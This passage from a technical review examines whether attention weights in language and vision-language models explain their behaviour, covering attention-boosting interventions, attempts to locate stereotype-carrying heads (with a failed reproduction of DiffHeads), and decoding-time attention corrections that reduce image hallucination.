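If the timing of attention matters, increasing it at the right moment should help. Gupta and colleagues tested this with pictures whose captions contradicted them about the position or orientation of objects. The models had to report both versions. The intervention boosted attention to the image at the first word of the picture's spatial relation, and to the caption at the first word of the caption's relation. It multiplied the selected weights by a constant, then rescaled the row to sum to 1. After rescaling, the selected tokens had about 11 times their original attention in LLaVA-OneVision and 13 times in Qwen2.5-VL, so an image that originally held 2% of the attention would hold about 22% or 26%, respectively.

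| Both relations correct (%) | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Timed boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21.3 | 8.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.7 | 16.1 | 53.4 |

The largest gain was in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which had attended mostly to the caption even when describing the picture. Qwen2.5-VL 7B already attended to the right source at each moment and gained only 2.7 points. This pattern is stronger evidence that attention plays a causal role than the average gain alone would be.

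Boosting attention to the image throughout the response was bound to hurt answers about the caption, but it also lowered accuracy on questions about the image in both 7-billion-parameter models. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, that accuracy fell from 55.7% to 29.0%. More attention to the image therefore isn't always better, even for visual questions. The timed version requires knowing which input each output word depends on. The fixed response format made that easy here, but ordinary conversation has no such format.

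### CausalMM and counterfactual attention maps

*Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduces CausalMM, a method that changes the whole attention map instead of selected weights. It starts from a causal diagram in which a model's prior knowledge, such as the fact that boats often appear on oceans, can influence the output directly or through attention. Attention is a mediator because it transmits some of this influence. Prior knowledge is a confounder because it affects both attention and the output, so the two can vary together without one causing the other.

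To estimate the effect of attention itself, CausalMM runs the model again with a counterfactual map, one that doesn't reflect the input in the usual way. Zhou and colleagues tried four kinds:

- **Random:** Random numbers replace the weights.
- **Uniform:** Every token gets the average weight.
- **Reversed:** Each weight becomes the largest weight minus its old value. The earlier weights of 0.534, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.072 would become 0, 0.337, 0.337 and 0.462.
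- **Shuffled:** The weights move to random places in the picture. Zhou and colleagues used this only in the vision encoder, because word order matters in the language model.

Whatever the model still predicts with such a map can't depend on its normal attention. CausalMM therefore favours answers that lose support when the map changes:

new score = original score + γ × (original score − counterfactual score)

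Each possible next token has a score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.8, but with random attention they score 1.9 and 1.0. The score for "yes" hardly depended on attention, so it probably came from prior knowledge. With γ = 1, the new scores are 2.1 for "yes" and 2.6 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

Random maps worked best. On the hardest yes-or-no questions about objects in COCO photographs, changing attention in both the vision encoder and the language model raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 78.6% to 83.7%. An older method that compares the original picture with a distorted one reached 81.1%. GPT-4o's overall rating of longer answers rose only from 84.7 to 85.0.

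These gains show that the comparison is useful, but not that it isolates prior knowledge, because a random map also disrupts attention that the model needs for grammar or for following the question. The method also doesn't identify which image patch or word was responsible for an answer, since it changes all the weights at once.

### The right image, the wrong answer

Attention weights can also indicate a better answer than the one the model gives. *Logit-Attention Divergence* asked models to choose the image that matched a caption. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision-8B chose position 7 almost half the time and never chose position 4. In five examples where the matching image was in position 4, average attention peaked there, but the model's preferred answer was position 3.

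The study describes this as looking at the correct answer but saying the wrong one. However, its results show that this is true only after a correction. The table gives LLaVA-OneVision-8B's accuracy with four very similar images, where chance is 25%.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own output | 49.56% |
| The image with the most attention | 42.36% |
| The same, after correcting for position | 64.38% |
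| Full method | 71.06% |

Raw attention identified the right image less accurately than the model's output did. The correction divides each image's attention by the average attention at its position, calculated by rotating the images in just five examples through the positions. The full method uses the corrected attention to estimate where the right image is, then removes the position bias that the model's output usually shows when the right image is there.

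The divergence is also much larger in some tasks than in others. In a test of detecting forged faces, corrected attention was right 86.0% of the time and the output only 35.0%. In five other tasks, the difference in accuracy ranged from −0.8 to +3.5 points. Attention therefore isn't generally more accurate than the output, though for some tasks it holds information that the model fails to turn into an answer. This may be because the model has to convert the image it has found into a number such as "4", and its preference for certain numbers interferes at that step.

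### Which conclusions need an intervention?

An attention map alone can show that attention itself is biased, if the weights follow position even when researchers move the content around. A map can also show when a model's attention shifts, if researchers compare the same tokens at different steps. Gupta and colleagues subtract each token group's average, which removes the constant share that goes to a sink.

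To determine which token contributed most to a head's output, researchers need the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Both are available from the same run of the model, so there is little reason to report raw weights alone.

Any claim that attention to something affected the answer needs to be tested with an intervention. Examples are the claims that a high text-dominance index makes a model ignore images and that a particular head produces stereotyped output. The test should include a control of similar size, since almost any large change can damage a model. Kang and colleagues, for example, compared blocking visual sinks with blocking the same number of random patches. Even with a control, a single intervention that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't prove that attention was irrelevant, because the information may have reached the answer through other tokens.

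## Do particular heads carry social stereotypes?

Some researchers suspect that language models stereotype people because their attention concentrates on a few loaded words, or because a few attention heads specialize in stereotypes. If so, developers could make a model fairer by spreading its attention more evenly or removing those heads. Several papers report that these methods work, but the most detailed attempt to reproduce one of them failed, and its results raise doubts about what such methods measure.

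### Spreading attention over more words

Attanasio and colleagues, who studied hate-speech classifiers that react to words like "Muslim", proposed that models memorize such words and use them as a shortcut. Their remedy, entropy-based attention regularization, changes the training loss to favour attention that covers more of the sentence:

loss = classification loss − α × attention entropy

Here α sets the strength of the penalty on narrow attention.

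Zayed and colleagues doubted that wider attention always helps. Spreading attention dilutes a stereotyped word that already has a high weight, but it may bring one in if the few high-weight words include none. Their method leaves training unchanged and afterwards multiplies every attention logit by a constant β, which spreads attention if β is below 1 and concentrates it if β is above 1. They chose the fairest β between 0 and 10 that reduced the classifier's performance on validation data by less than 3%.

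They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares predictions before and after swapping the gendered words in a set of template sentences:

parity = 1 − |share flagged before the swap − share flagged after it|

If a classifier flags 30% of the sentences as sexist before the swap and 24% after it, its parity is 0.94. A useless classifier that flags every sentence would have a parity of 1, which is why the limit on lost performance matters.

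The table gives the best β and the change in parity from each method, compared with an ordinary classifier.

| Task | Model | Best β | Change with β | Change with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | BERT | 0.5 | +1.9% | −3.3% |
| Sexist tweets | RoBERTa | 4 | +0.9% | −0.2% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | BERT | 0.3 | +2.7% | −1.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 9 | +2.3% | +0.3% |
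| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | BERT | 0.4 | +2.3% | −0.1% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | RoBERTa | 0.5 | +0.6% | −0.4% |

BERT became fairer with wider attention on all three datasets, as Attanasio and colleagues would predict, but RoBERTa did best with narrower attention on two of them. Narrow attention therefore can't be a general cause of unfair predictions. The best setting also depended on the training data. RoBERTa's best β fell from 4 to 0.9 when Zayed and colleagues randomly swapped gendered words in the tweets before training.

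Oddly, spreading out BERT's attention after training helped, but penalizing concentrated attention during training didn't. Perhaps the other weights adapted to the penalty and kept the shortcut. Many of the differences are also small compared with how much they varied across five training runs.

A single β can't target stereotyped words because, for given logits, it preserves the order of the weights in a row, so the word with the highest weight still ranks first. These classifiers had only 110 to 125 million parameters. Zayed and colleagues also reduced the toxicity of text from GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which are also small and old.

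### Scoring heads and removing them

Later methods try to find the individual heads responsible. They score each head, set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero (an ablation), and measure the model's bias again. They differ mainly in how they compute the score.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, started from the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which checks whether a model's vectors for words like "emotional" lie closer to its vectors for female words than to those for male words. They multiplied each head's output by a mask m, normally 1, and calculated how sensitive the test result is to that mask:

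head score = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

A positive score means that turning the head down slightly should reduce the measured association. Most of the 144 heads in BERT and the small GPT-2 scored close to zero, while a few scored much higher. Some had negative scores, so removing them should make the bias worse.

To check the scores, Yang and colleagues took 500 sentences from a Reddit forum known for sexist posts and swapped the gendered words, for example changing "women are emotional" to "men are emotional". After the swap, the stereotyped word gave significantly less attention to the gendered word in heads with positive scores, while the other heads showed no significant change. This supports the scores, although the test measured attention weights rather than the model's output. Yang and colleagues also report that masking a small set of high-scoring heads reduced measured bias with little harm to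 language modelling.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, made a stereotype easier to trace by first adding it to the model. They created a new token for an imaginary country and trained only that token's vectors, using 500 short texts in which its people were, for example, always late. The rest of the model stayed frozen. They then asked questions about the imaginary country and scored each head by how much it favoured the stereotyped answer:

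head score = contribution to the stereotyped answer's logit − contribution to the neutral answer's logit

These are output logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token, and the method uses only the first token of each answer.

Islam and colleagues tested the ablated models on real countries. Another language model rated the stereotypes in the resulting texts from 0 to 3. Across five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, combining ablation with a prompt that made the model explain possible stereotypes before answering lowered the average rating from 1.18 to 0.51. The prompt alone lowered it to 0.75.

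A separate test removed 12 heads from the original models and compared them with 12 random heads. The method had found the selected heads only with the help of the added token.

| Stereotype rating | Original | 12 random heads removed | 12 selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
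| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Ablating the selected heads lowered the rating more than ablating random heads in every model, but random heads still produced nearly half of the average reduction, and more than three quarters of the reduction in Llama 3.1 8B. A drop in the rating is therefore weak evidence that the ablated heads carry stereotypes unless it clearly exceeds the drop from ablating random heads.

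In another experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, Islam and colleagues did the reverse, copying the activity of 30 selected heads from a run with the imaginary country into the original model. The stereotype rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the 2.00 of the model with the added token. These heads can evidently transmit a stereotype, though this one was artificial.

### DiffHeads and the choice between two groups

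*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DiffHeads. It uses questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." The model answers either directly or after reasoning step by step, and another language model labels each response fair or unfair. Direct answers were unfair far more often than step-by-step ones in all eight models tested, including four closed ones.

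Han and colleagues then score each head on the two sets of responses:

head score = average over response tokens of max(0, c · r)²

Here c is the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and r is a reference vector computed from the response. A high score means the head pushes strongly toward that response. DiffHeads removes heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

In single-question conversations, removing the selected heads reduced the share of unfair direct answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random heads instead gave 68.1% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen. Across single-question and two-question conversations, the average reduction was 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for reasoned ones. Han and colleagues say the method barely affects the models' other abilities, but Llama's score on a general-knowledge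 test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%.

They attribute the difference between direct and reasoned answers to heads that are active during direct answers and mostly dormant during reasoned ones. But when they masked such heads in Qwen2.5-7B, unfairness changed by up to 18 points for direct answers and up to 60 for reasoned ones. This seems to conflict with their explanation, because masking mostly dormant heads should have had less effect on the reasoned answers.

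A head can also contain information about stereotypes that barely affects the model's output. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the activity of attention heads. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the most informative 5% or so of the entries in the heads' outputs reduced its accuracy to chance. But removing the high-impact entries from the models themselves barely changed how often they preferred the stereotyped sentence in a pair. That share fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 small and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama 3.2 1B, where 50% would be neutral. In GPT-2, token embeddings alone gave about 73% accuracy, so the information is present before any attention head acts on it.

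### A misleading correlation with response length

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tried to reproduce DiffHeads on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts asked the models to play a role and choose between two social groups. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group and as fair if it declined or hedged. Alam did reproduce the behaviour that DiffHeads is meant to explain, as direct answers were again unfair much more often than reasoned ones (80% against 23% for Qwen and 78% against 17% for Llama).

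Alam then checked whether the head scores might reflect response length rather than bias. The fairness map gives, for each head, the difference between its scores on unfair and fair responses. A second map used the same scores but compared long responses with short ones, ignoring fairness. The correlation between the two maps was −0.950 for Qwen and −0.768 for Llama. Nine of Qwen's ten most "biased" heads were among the ten that responded least to long answers.

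Correlations could not separate length from fairness in any of this data, because short answers were mostly unfair and long ones mostly fair. Length had seemed a good explanation, since choosing a group can take one word and declining usually takes a few sentences. Four further checks also supported it, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of each response.

Alam separated answer length from unfairness by changing the instructions. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under four prompts. Two were the original prompts, one asked for a choice with a detailed explanation, and one asked for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been rare. The ten selected heads stayed the same. The table shows how the heads' score correlates with length and with the unfair label.

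| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |
| All four together | −0.758 | |

The correlation between answer length and score was strongly negative under one prompt, absent under another and positive under a third. If the heads tracked length, it should be clearly negative under every prompt. Length explained only 1% of the variance in the score for one-sentence answers, which averaged ten tokens. The strong overall correlation arose mostly because answers to different prompts differed in both length and score.

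Which of the four prompts a response came from was the best predictor of its score, explaining 64% of the variance, compared with 52% for length and the fairness label together. Scores tended to be high for the ten-token answers and for the reasoned ones, which averaged about 384 tokens, but low for the explanations of about 165 tokens, so they didn't rise or fall steadily with length.

### Why the label can't settle it

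The score did correlate with the unfair label under every prompt, but this is weak support for the idea of bias heads because the label is hard to separate from whether the answer names a group. An answer is unfair by definition if it chooses a group, and choosing a group normally means naming it. For example, "Men" is labeled unfair, while "Trustworthiness isn't determined by gender" names no group and is labeled fair. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfair label and the presence of a group's name agreed in 59 of 60 cases.

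A head that scores high on unfair answers might therefore promote stereotypes, help write any group's name, or help the model commit to an answer. The data fit all three explanations equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability, and collecting more responses of the same kind wouldn't help. Alam suggests changing the test instead, for example by keeping the prompt the same for fair and unfair responses or by comparing the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

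Alam also found no evidence that bias heads sit mainly in the last layers. In the main analysis, the last four layers accounted for about 7% of the difference between unfair and fair scores in both models, roughly half of what an even spread across layers would give.

### What happened when the heads were removed

The description of DiffHeads doesn't specify which layer's vectors form the reference r, so Alam tried two versions, one using the final layer and one using the same layer as the head. The choice matters, since the two versions shared only two of ten heads on Qwen. The table shows the results on 80 new questions. Before any ablation, 76.2% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 70.8% of Llama's were unfair.

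| Model and reference | Unfair after ablation | Became fair | Became unfair | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen, same layer | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama, same layer | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 58.2% | not counted | not counted | 25 |

Only the last set seemed to reduce unfairness, but Alam excluded it because 25 of its 80 answers could not be classified. One of the other sets made Qwen significantly less fair.

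For comparison, Alam removed ten random sets of heads from each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Among the random sets that didn't break too many answers, unfairness ranged from 64.1% to 100% on Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% on Llama. The selected sets in the first and third rows fell well inside these ranges. A comparison with just one random set could therefore give almost any result, which makes the random baselines in earlier papers hard to interpret.

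Alam's conclusion that no tested set of heads reduced unfairness holds for the sets chosen by score, but not for the random ones. On Qwen, one random set turned nine unfair answers into fair ones, and another turned eight. Neither turned any fair answers into unfair ones, and each produced only one or two unclassifiable answers. Both changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A scoring method that happened to select either set would have looked successful.

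To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam also removed heads with the opposite profile, which scored high on fair answers but not on unfair ones. This turned eight of Qwen's fair answers and 13 of Llama's into unfair ones, and turned no unfair answers into fair ones. The procedure can clearly detect changes in refusals, but the score may not be good at finding the heads responsible for them, since removing several random sets of heads from Qwen eliminated as many refusals or more.

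On Qwen, with the same-layer reference, removing the supposed bias heads had almost the same effect as removing their opposites. Each removal turned eight fair answers into unfair ones. If the score separated biased heads from fair ones, the effects should have differed. Alam thinks the score may reflect refusal behaviour rather than stereotypes.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than any of these ablations. On 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 96.7% of the time when playing its role and 18.0% of the time without the role. Keeping the role but adding an instruction to be fair reduced the figure to 27.9%.

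### How broken output can count as fair

An ablation can damage a model so badly that it repeats words or stops making sense. A test that checks only whether the model chooses men over women will find nothing unfair in a garbled answer that makes no choice. Han and colleagues' judge can label an answer only fair or unfair, and its instructions define a refusal as fair, so it could easily label such an answer fair too.

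The excluded Llama set shows how much the treatment of unclassifiable answers matters. Of its 80 answers, 55 were classifiable, and about 32 of those (58.2%) were unfair. Counting the other 25 as fair would lower the rate to 40%, which would look like a large improvement on 70.8%. Leaving them out can still skew the rate, because the damage may not affect fair and unfair answers equally.

Some broken text is also mistaken for a normal refusal. In an earlier test with 100 questions, one random set of heads seemed to make 19 of Qwen's answers fair. Fourteen of those 19 contained errors such as doubled words, compared with 20 of the other 81. When Alam excluded all the damaged answers, the improvement disappeared.

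This doesn't prove that broken output caused DiffHeads' gains. Its Llama model still solved 82.1% of a set of maths problems, down from 86.3%. But the gains appeared in answers about social groups, and maths problems don't test whether those answers were still coherent.

### How far the audit reaches

Alam's paper is a single-author preprint, and Alam also did all the human labelling used to check the automatic labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 87% of 120 cases. Alam chose heads using 60 questions, while Han and colleagues had 2,516, and ran both models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. The smaller sample probably didn't make the selection random, since head scores from two halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.95. The rounding might matter, but Alam didn't test this.

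Alam also had to guess parts of the method, because Han and colleagues don't specify the reference vector or how many heads to remove, and their equation for choosing the heads doesn't match their description of it. Another reading of the method might select heads that work. The prompts in the four-prompt experiment all differ in wording, layout and requested format, so it can't show which of these affected the score.

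Alam's audit directly tested only DiffHeads. It did not rerun Yang and colleagues' gradient score, BiasGym, or a head-pruning method by Zayed and others that removes heads one at a time to see how bias changes. Response length is unlikely to affect Yang and colleagues' test, which compares word vectors rather than written answers. Alam argues, plausibly but without testing it, that tests using pairs of nearly identical sentences have the same identification problem, because a head that reacts to "women" in place of "men" may be reacting only to the change of word.

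This criticism applies less to BiasGym because it rates stereotypes in open-ended texts, and its selected heads outperformed random ones in all five models. Its copying experiment is also the most direct evidence that certain heads can transmit a stereotype. But Islam and colleagues report only one random result per model. They would need many more to show that the selected heads are special, because Alam's random sets varied widely.

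## Can attention be corrected while the model generates?

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything that head does. A less drastic option is to keep the head and change where it attends while the model generates its response. This requires no training. Most such methods try to reduce hallucination by moving attention from the text to the image. They improve scores on the usual tests, mostly in open-weight models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, but some of the gain comes from shorter or more cautious answers.

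### Adding a constant to the logits

The simplest correction adds a constant ε to the attention logits of chosen tokens, such as those of the image. This multiplies these tokens' terms in the softmax by e^ε and leaves the others unchanged. If the chosen tokens had a combined share s of the attention, they now have

new share = s·e^ε / (s·e^ε + 1 − s)

| Original share | ε = −5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
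|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99995 |

Multiplying the chosen weights by a constant and rescaling the row, as Gupta and colleagues did in their timed boost, has exactly the same effect. Temperature scaling differs because it multiplies every logit, and position calibration differs because it needs a separate estimate for each position.

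The chosen tokens keep their weights relative to one another, so an offset on the whole image strengthens a patch of blank sky by the same factor as the patch that shows the answer.

The offset also takes attention from the sink. Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token (the sink), 0.10 to the image and 0.30 to other text. With ε = 3, these shares become 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the weight that affects the output rises from 0.40 to 0.79, so a head that was contributing little contributes about twice as much.

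PASTA, a method from 2023, applies this idea to text. The user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction, and selected heads then attend less to everything else. Two methods from 2024, OPERA and PAI, aim to reduce hallucination about images. OPERA compares several candidate continuations, penalizes those in which attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, and backtracks if the pattern persists. PAI raises attention on all image tokens by a fixed factor. Newer methods try to select where and when to adjust attention.

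Researchers usually test these methods with two measures, CHAIR and POPE. For CHAIR, the model writes captions for photographs. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions that name at least one object not in the photograph, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of all named objects that are not in the photograph. For POPE, the model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

### Owl acts when the image gets little attention

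Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, introduced a method called Owl. For each generated token and each layer, it computes

ratio = average attention per image token / average attention per text token

This is the inverse of the dominance index, but for one token and one layer at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated words tended to have low ratios. Yu and colleagues measured the ratio on 2,000 hallucinated examples and set each layer's threshold at the 80th percentile. When the ratio falls below the threshold, Owl strengthens its correction by

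extra = 0.2 × (threshold − ratio) / threshold

(The published formula has the opposite sign, which contradicts the description and is probably a misprint.) If the threshold is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.10, the extra is 0.10. For LLaVA-1.5, this raises the basic settings from 0.4 to 0.5 for the image and from 0.5 to 0.6 for the text.

Owl then computes the next token twice. One version multiplies attention to the image by 1.5 and attention to the text by 0.4. The other does the reverse, with factors of 0.5 and 1.6, to imitate a model that relies too much on text. The final score favours words that do better in the first version:

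score = 1.2 × log(probability with more image) − 0.2 × log(probability with more text)

Suppose "knife" has a probability of 0.30 in the first version and 0.60 in the second, while "spoon" has 0.28 and 0.10. The scores are −1.34 for "knife" and −1.07 for "spoon", so the model writes "spoon".

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and VCD compares the original picture with a distorted one.

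| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.4 | 16.4 | 108.7 |
| VCD | 44.6 | 14.4 | 93.8 |
| OPERA | 42.2 | 13.1 | 89.5 |
| CausalMM | 35.8 | 12.3 | 87.6 |
| PAI | 31.8 | 10.3 | 85.2 |
| Owl | 26.2 | 8.1 | 98.4 |

Owl also had the lowest hallucination rates in MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, two other early vision-language models. However, Yu and colleagues report the best of 20 runs, so their figures are better than a typical run would produce.

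Like the dominance index, the ratio depends on token counts. It rises as a caption gets longer, even if the image's share of attention stays the same, so a fixed threshold triggers less often.

### AIR changes 20 heads

Owl changes attention in whole layers, whereas Attention Imbalance Rectification (AIR) acts on selected heads. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, removed one head at a time and recorded how much the probability of each generated word fell. They scored heads by

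head score = (average fall for hallucinated words − average fall for other words) / √(sum of the two variances)

They then selected the 20 heads with the highest scores. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these heads gave text 5.1 times as much total attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head and 1.5 times for the 20 lowest-scoring heads. These ratios count all text tokens, so a sink on the first token could account for part of the difference.

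Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that the selected heads inherited their attention patterns from Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built on. These heads' attention maps had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with Vicuna's, compared with 0.69 for the low-scoring heads.

When text gets more than 0.3 of the attention in a selected head, AIR multiplies the weights on text by 0.1 and those on the image by 3.5. A head that gave 0.84 to text and 0.16 to the image would then give 0.08 to text and 0.56 to the image. The ratio of image to text attention rises by a factor of 35, which corresponds to a logit offset of about 3.6. A second step evens out the attention by moving each weight 30% of the way towards the average.

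AIR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 51.8 to 28.8 on captions of up to 256 tokens. The next-best method, AD-HH, which also reduces selected heads' reliance on text, reached 35.2. Most of AIR's gain came from moving attention to the image, which alone lowered CHAIR-S to 32.1. The evening-out step alone lowered it to 48.6. The full method also raised the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, from 27.6 to 32.0.

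The benefit shrank in larger models. CHAIR-S fell from 46.3 to 31.0 in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, but only from 25.7 to 23.2 in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. With 500 pictures, the usual number, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller drop may be noise.

The paper's ablations don't include a control that applies the same change to 20 random heads. Alam's results with random sets suggest that this control matters, because changing other heads might also reduce hallucination.

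### SPAR subtracts what all the words share

Increasing attention to the image helps little if it goes to useless patches. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed that text tokens in the early layers of LLaVA models attend heavily to the same image positions whatever the text is about. They call this structural bias and regard visual sinks as only its most visible part.

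Their method, SPAR, averages each patch's attention over all text tokens and subtracts a multiple of this average:

purified attention = max(0, attention − (1 + S) × average)

S lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for patches whose hidden states have high variance, which is typical of sinks. SPAR then returns some of the removed attention to the surviving patches. It returns more when the remaining attention is concentrated on a few of them, which it treats as a sign of confidence. In the invented example below, the current word is "dog", S is 0.5 for every patch, and SPAR returns 90% of what it removed.

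| Patch | Attention from "dog" | Average over all words | After subtraction | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's head | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.129 |
| Dog's tail | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.065 |

A patch's average can reflect real relevance. In "a red silk skirt", several words should attend to the same patch, which raises its average, so SPAR subtracts more. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues present S as a safeguard against this, but 1 + S is never less than 1, so S can only increase the subtraction. It's unclear why, but S does seem to help. Removing it lowered accuracy in one of their tests from 41.7% to 35.2%.

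SPAR changes only the first two layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised average accuracy on POPE from 76.7% to 85.2%. It had a smaller effect on captions, where CHAIR-S fell by 6.0 points to 49.0 and CHAIR-I fell by 2.3 points to 14.0. SPAR also works alongside other methods. Adding it to ONLY, which intervenes in a single layer, lowered CHAIR-S from 49.8 to 31.4.

### Giving the first token something to carry

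A method can put useful information in an attention sink instead of taking attention away from it. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token, a beginning-of-sequence marker, attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model processes the prompt. The causal mask normally prevents this. The first token then carries a summary of the image and the instruction, which later tokens can use because they already attend to that token.

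They compared this with two other first-token methods. ZeroTuning rescales the attention that each head gives the first token, and SinkTrack adds information from outside the attention mechanism to the token's representation. They tested all three with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Prompt only | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
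|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.0 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.9 |

BOS Summary's gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points are consistent but about as large as the reported standard deviations. They come mainly from multi-step reasoning and general questions. On POPE, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 1.2 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 0.4, and with Gemma 3 4B all three methods did worse than a prompt for a direct answer. Zhu and colleagues cite a related method, OutRo, whose developers found that changing the mask alone gave only marginal gains on video questions.

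The change also weakened the sink and moved attention towards the prompt's content. This fits the earlier explanation that sinks depend on the first token having nearly the same key in every prompt.

### Better use of the image, or fewer claims about it?

A model can avoid naming absent objects by using the image better or by naming fewer objects. Yu and colleagues found that raising attention only on the image reduced hallucination but also shortened the captions. Raising attention on the text increased hallucination and lengthened the captions.

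AIR's results show how much length matters. The table gives CHAIR-S for captions of up to 256 and up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Greedy, 256 | AIR, 256 | Greedy, 64 | AIR, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.8 | 28.8 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.0 | 21.3 | 28.8 | 17.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.7 | 30.1 | 29.8 | 16.3 |
| Shikra | 55.4 | 30.3 | 22.3 | 12.9 |

In three of the four models, cutting captions off at 64 tokens reduced CHAIR-S at least as much as AIR did. In LLaVA-1.5, the shorter limit also lowered CHAIR-I from 13.7 to 6.2, so objects named later in a caption are more often wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues don't report caption lengths, so part of AIR's gain at 256 tokens may come from shorter text. At 64 tokens, where lengths can differ less, AIR still lowered CHAIR-S by 29% to 45%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

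The evidence is weaker for some newer models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AIR reduced CHAIR-S by 23% but CHAIR-I by only 6%, and InternVL3.5-8B showed a similar pattern. This is consistent with the models mainly naming fewer objects, although CHAIR scores alone can't confirm it. In DeepSeek-VL2, both measures fell by about 40%.

The published caption lengths for Owl and PAI allow a rough estimate of how much shorter captions alone would reduce hallucination. If every word carried the same risk, shortening the captions from 108.7 to PAI's 85.2 would lower CHAIR-S from 47.4 to about 40, half of PAI's actual reduction. Shortening them to Owl's 98.4 would lower it to about 44, roughly a sixth of Owl's reduction. These estimates probably understate the effect of length because later words carry more risk. Still, GPT-4V rated Owl's captions for LLaVA-1.5 as more detailed than the baseline's (5.90 against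 5.30), so Owl may not simply be leaving things out.

On POPE, a more cautious model answers "no" more often. SPAR raised average precision from 71.8% to 85.8% but lowered recall from 90.4% to 85.7%. The answers can be reconstructed from the published figures for the hardest COCO questions, where the absent objects are easy to confuse with real ones. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the 3,000 questions.

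| LLaVA-1.5 | Correct "yes" | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,294 | 471 |
| With SPAR | 1,183 | 183 |

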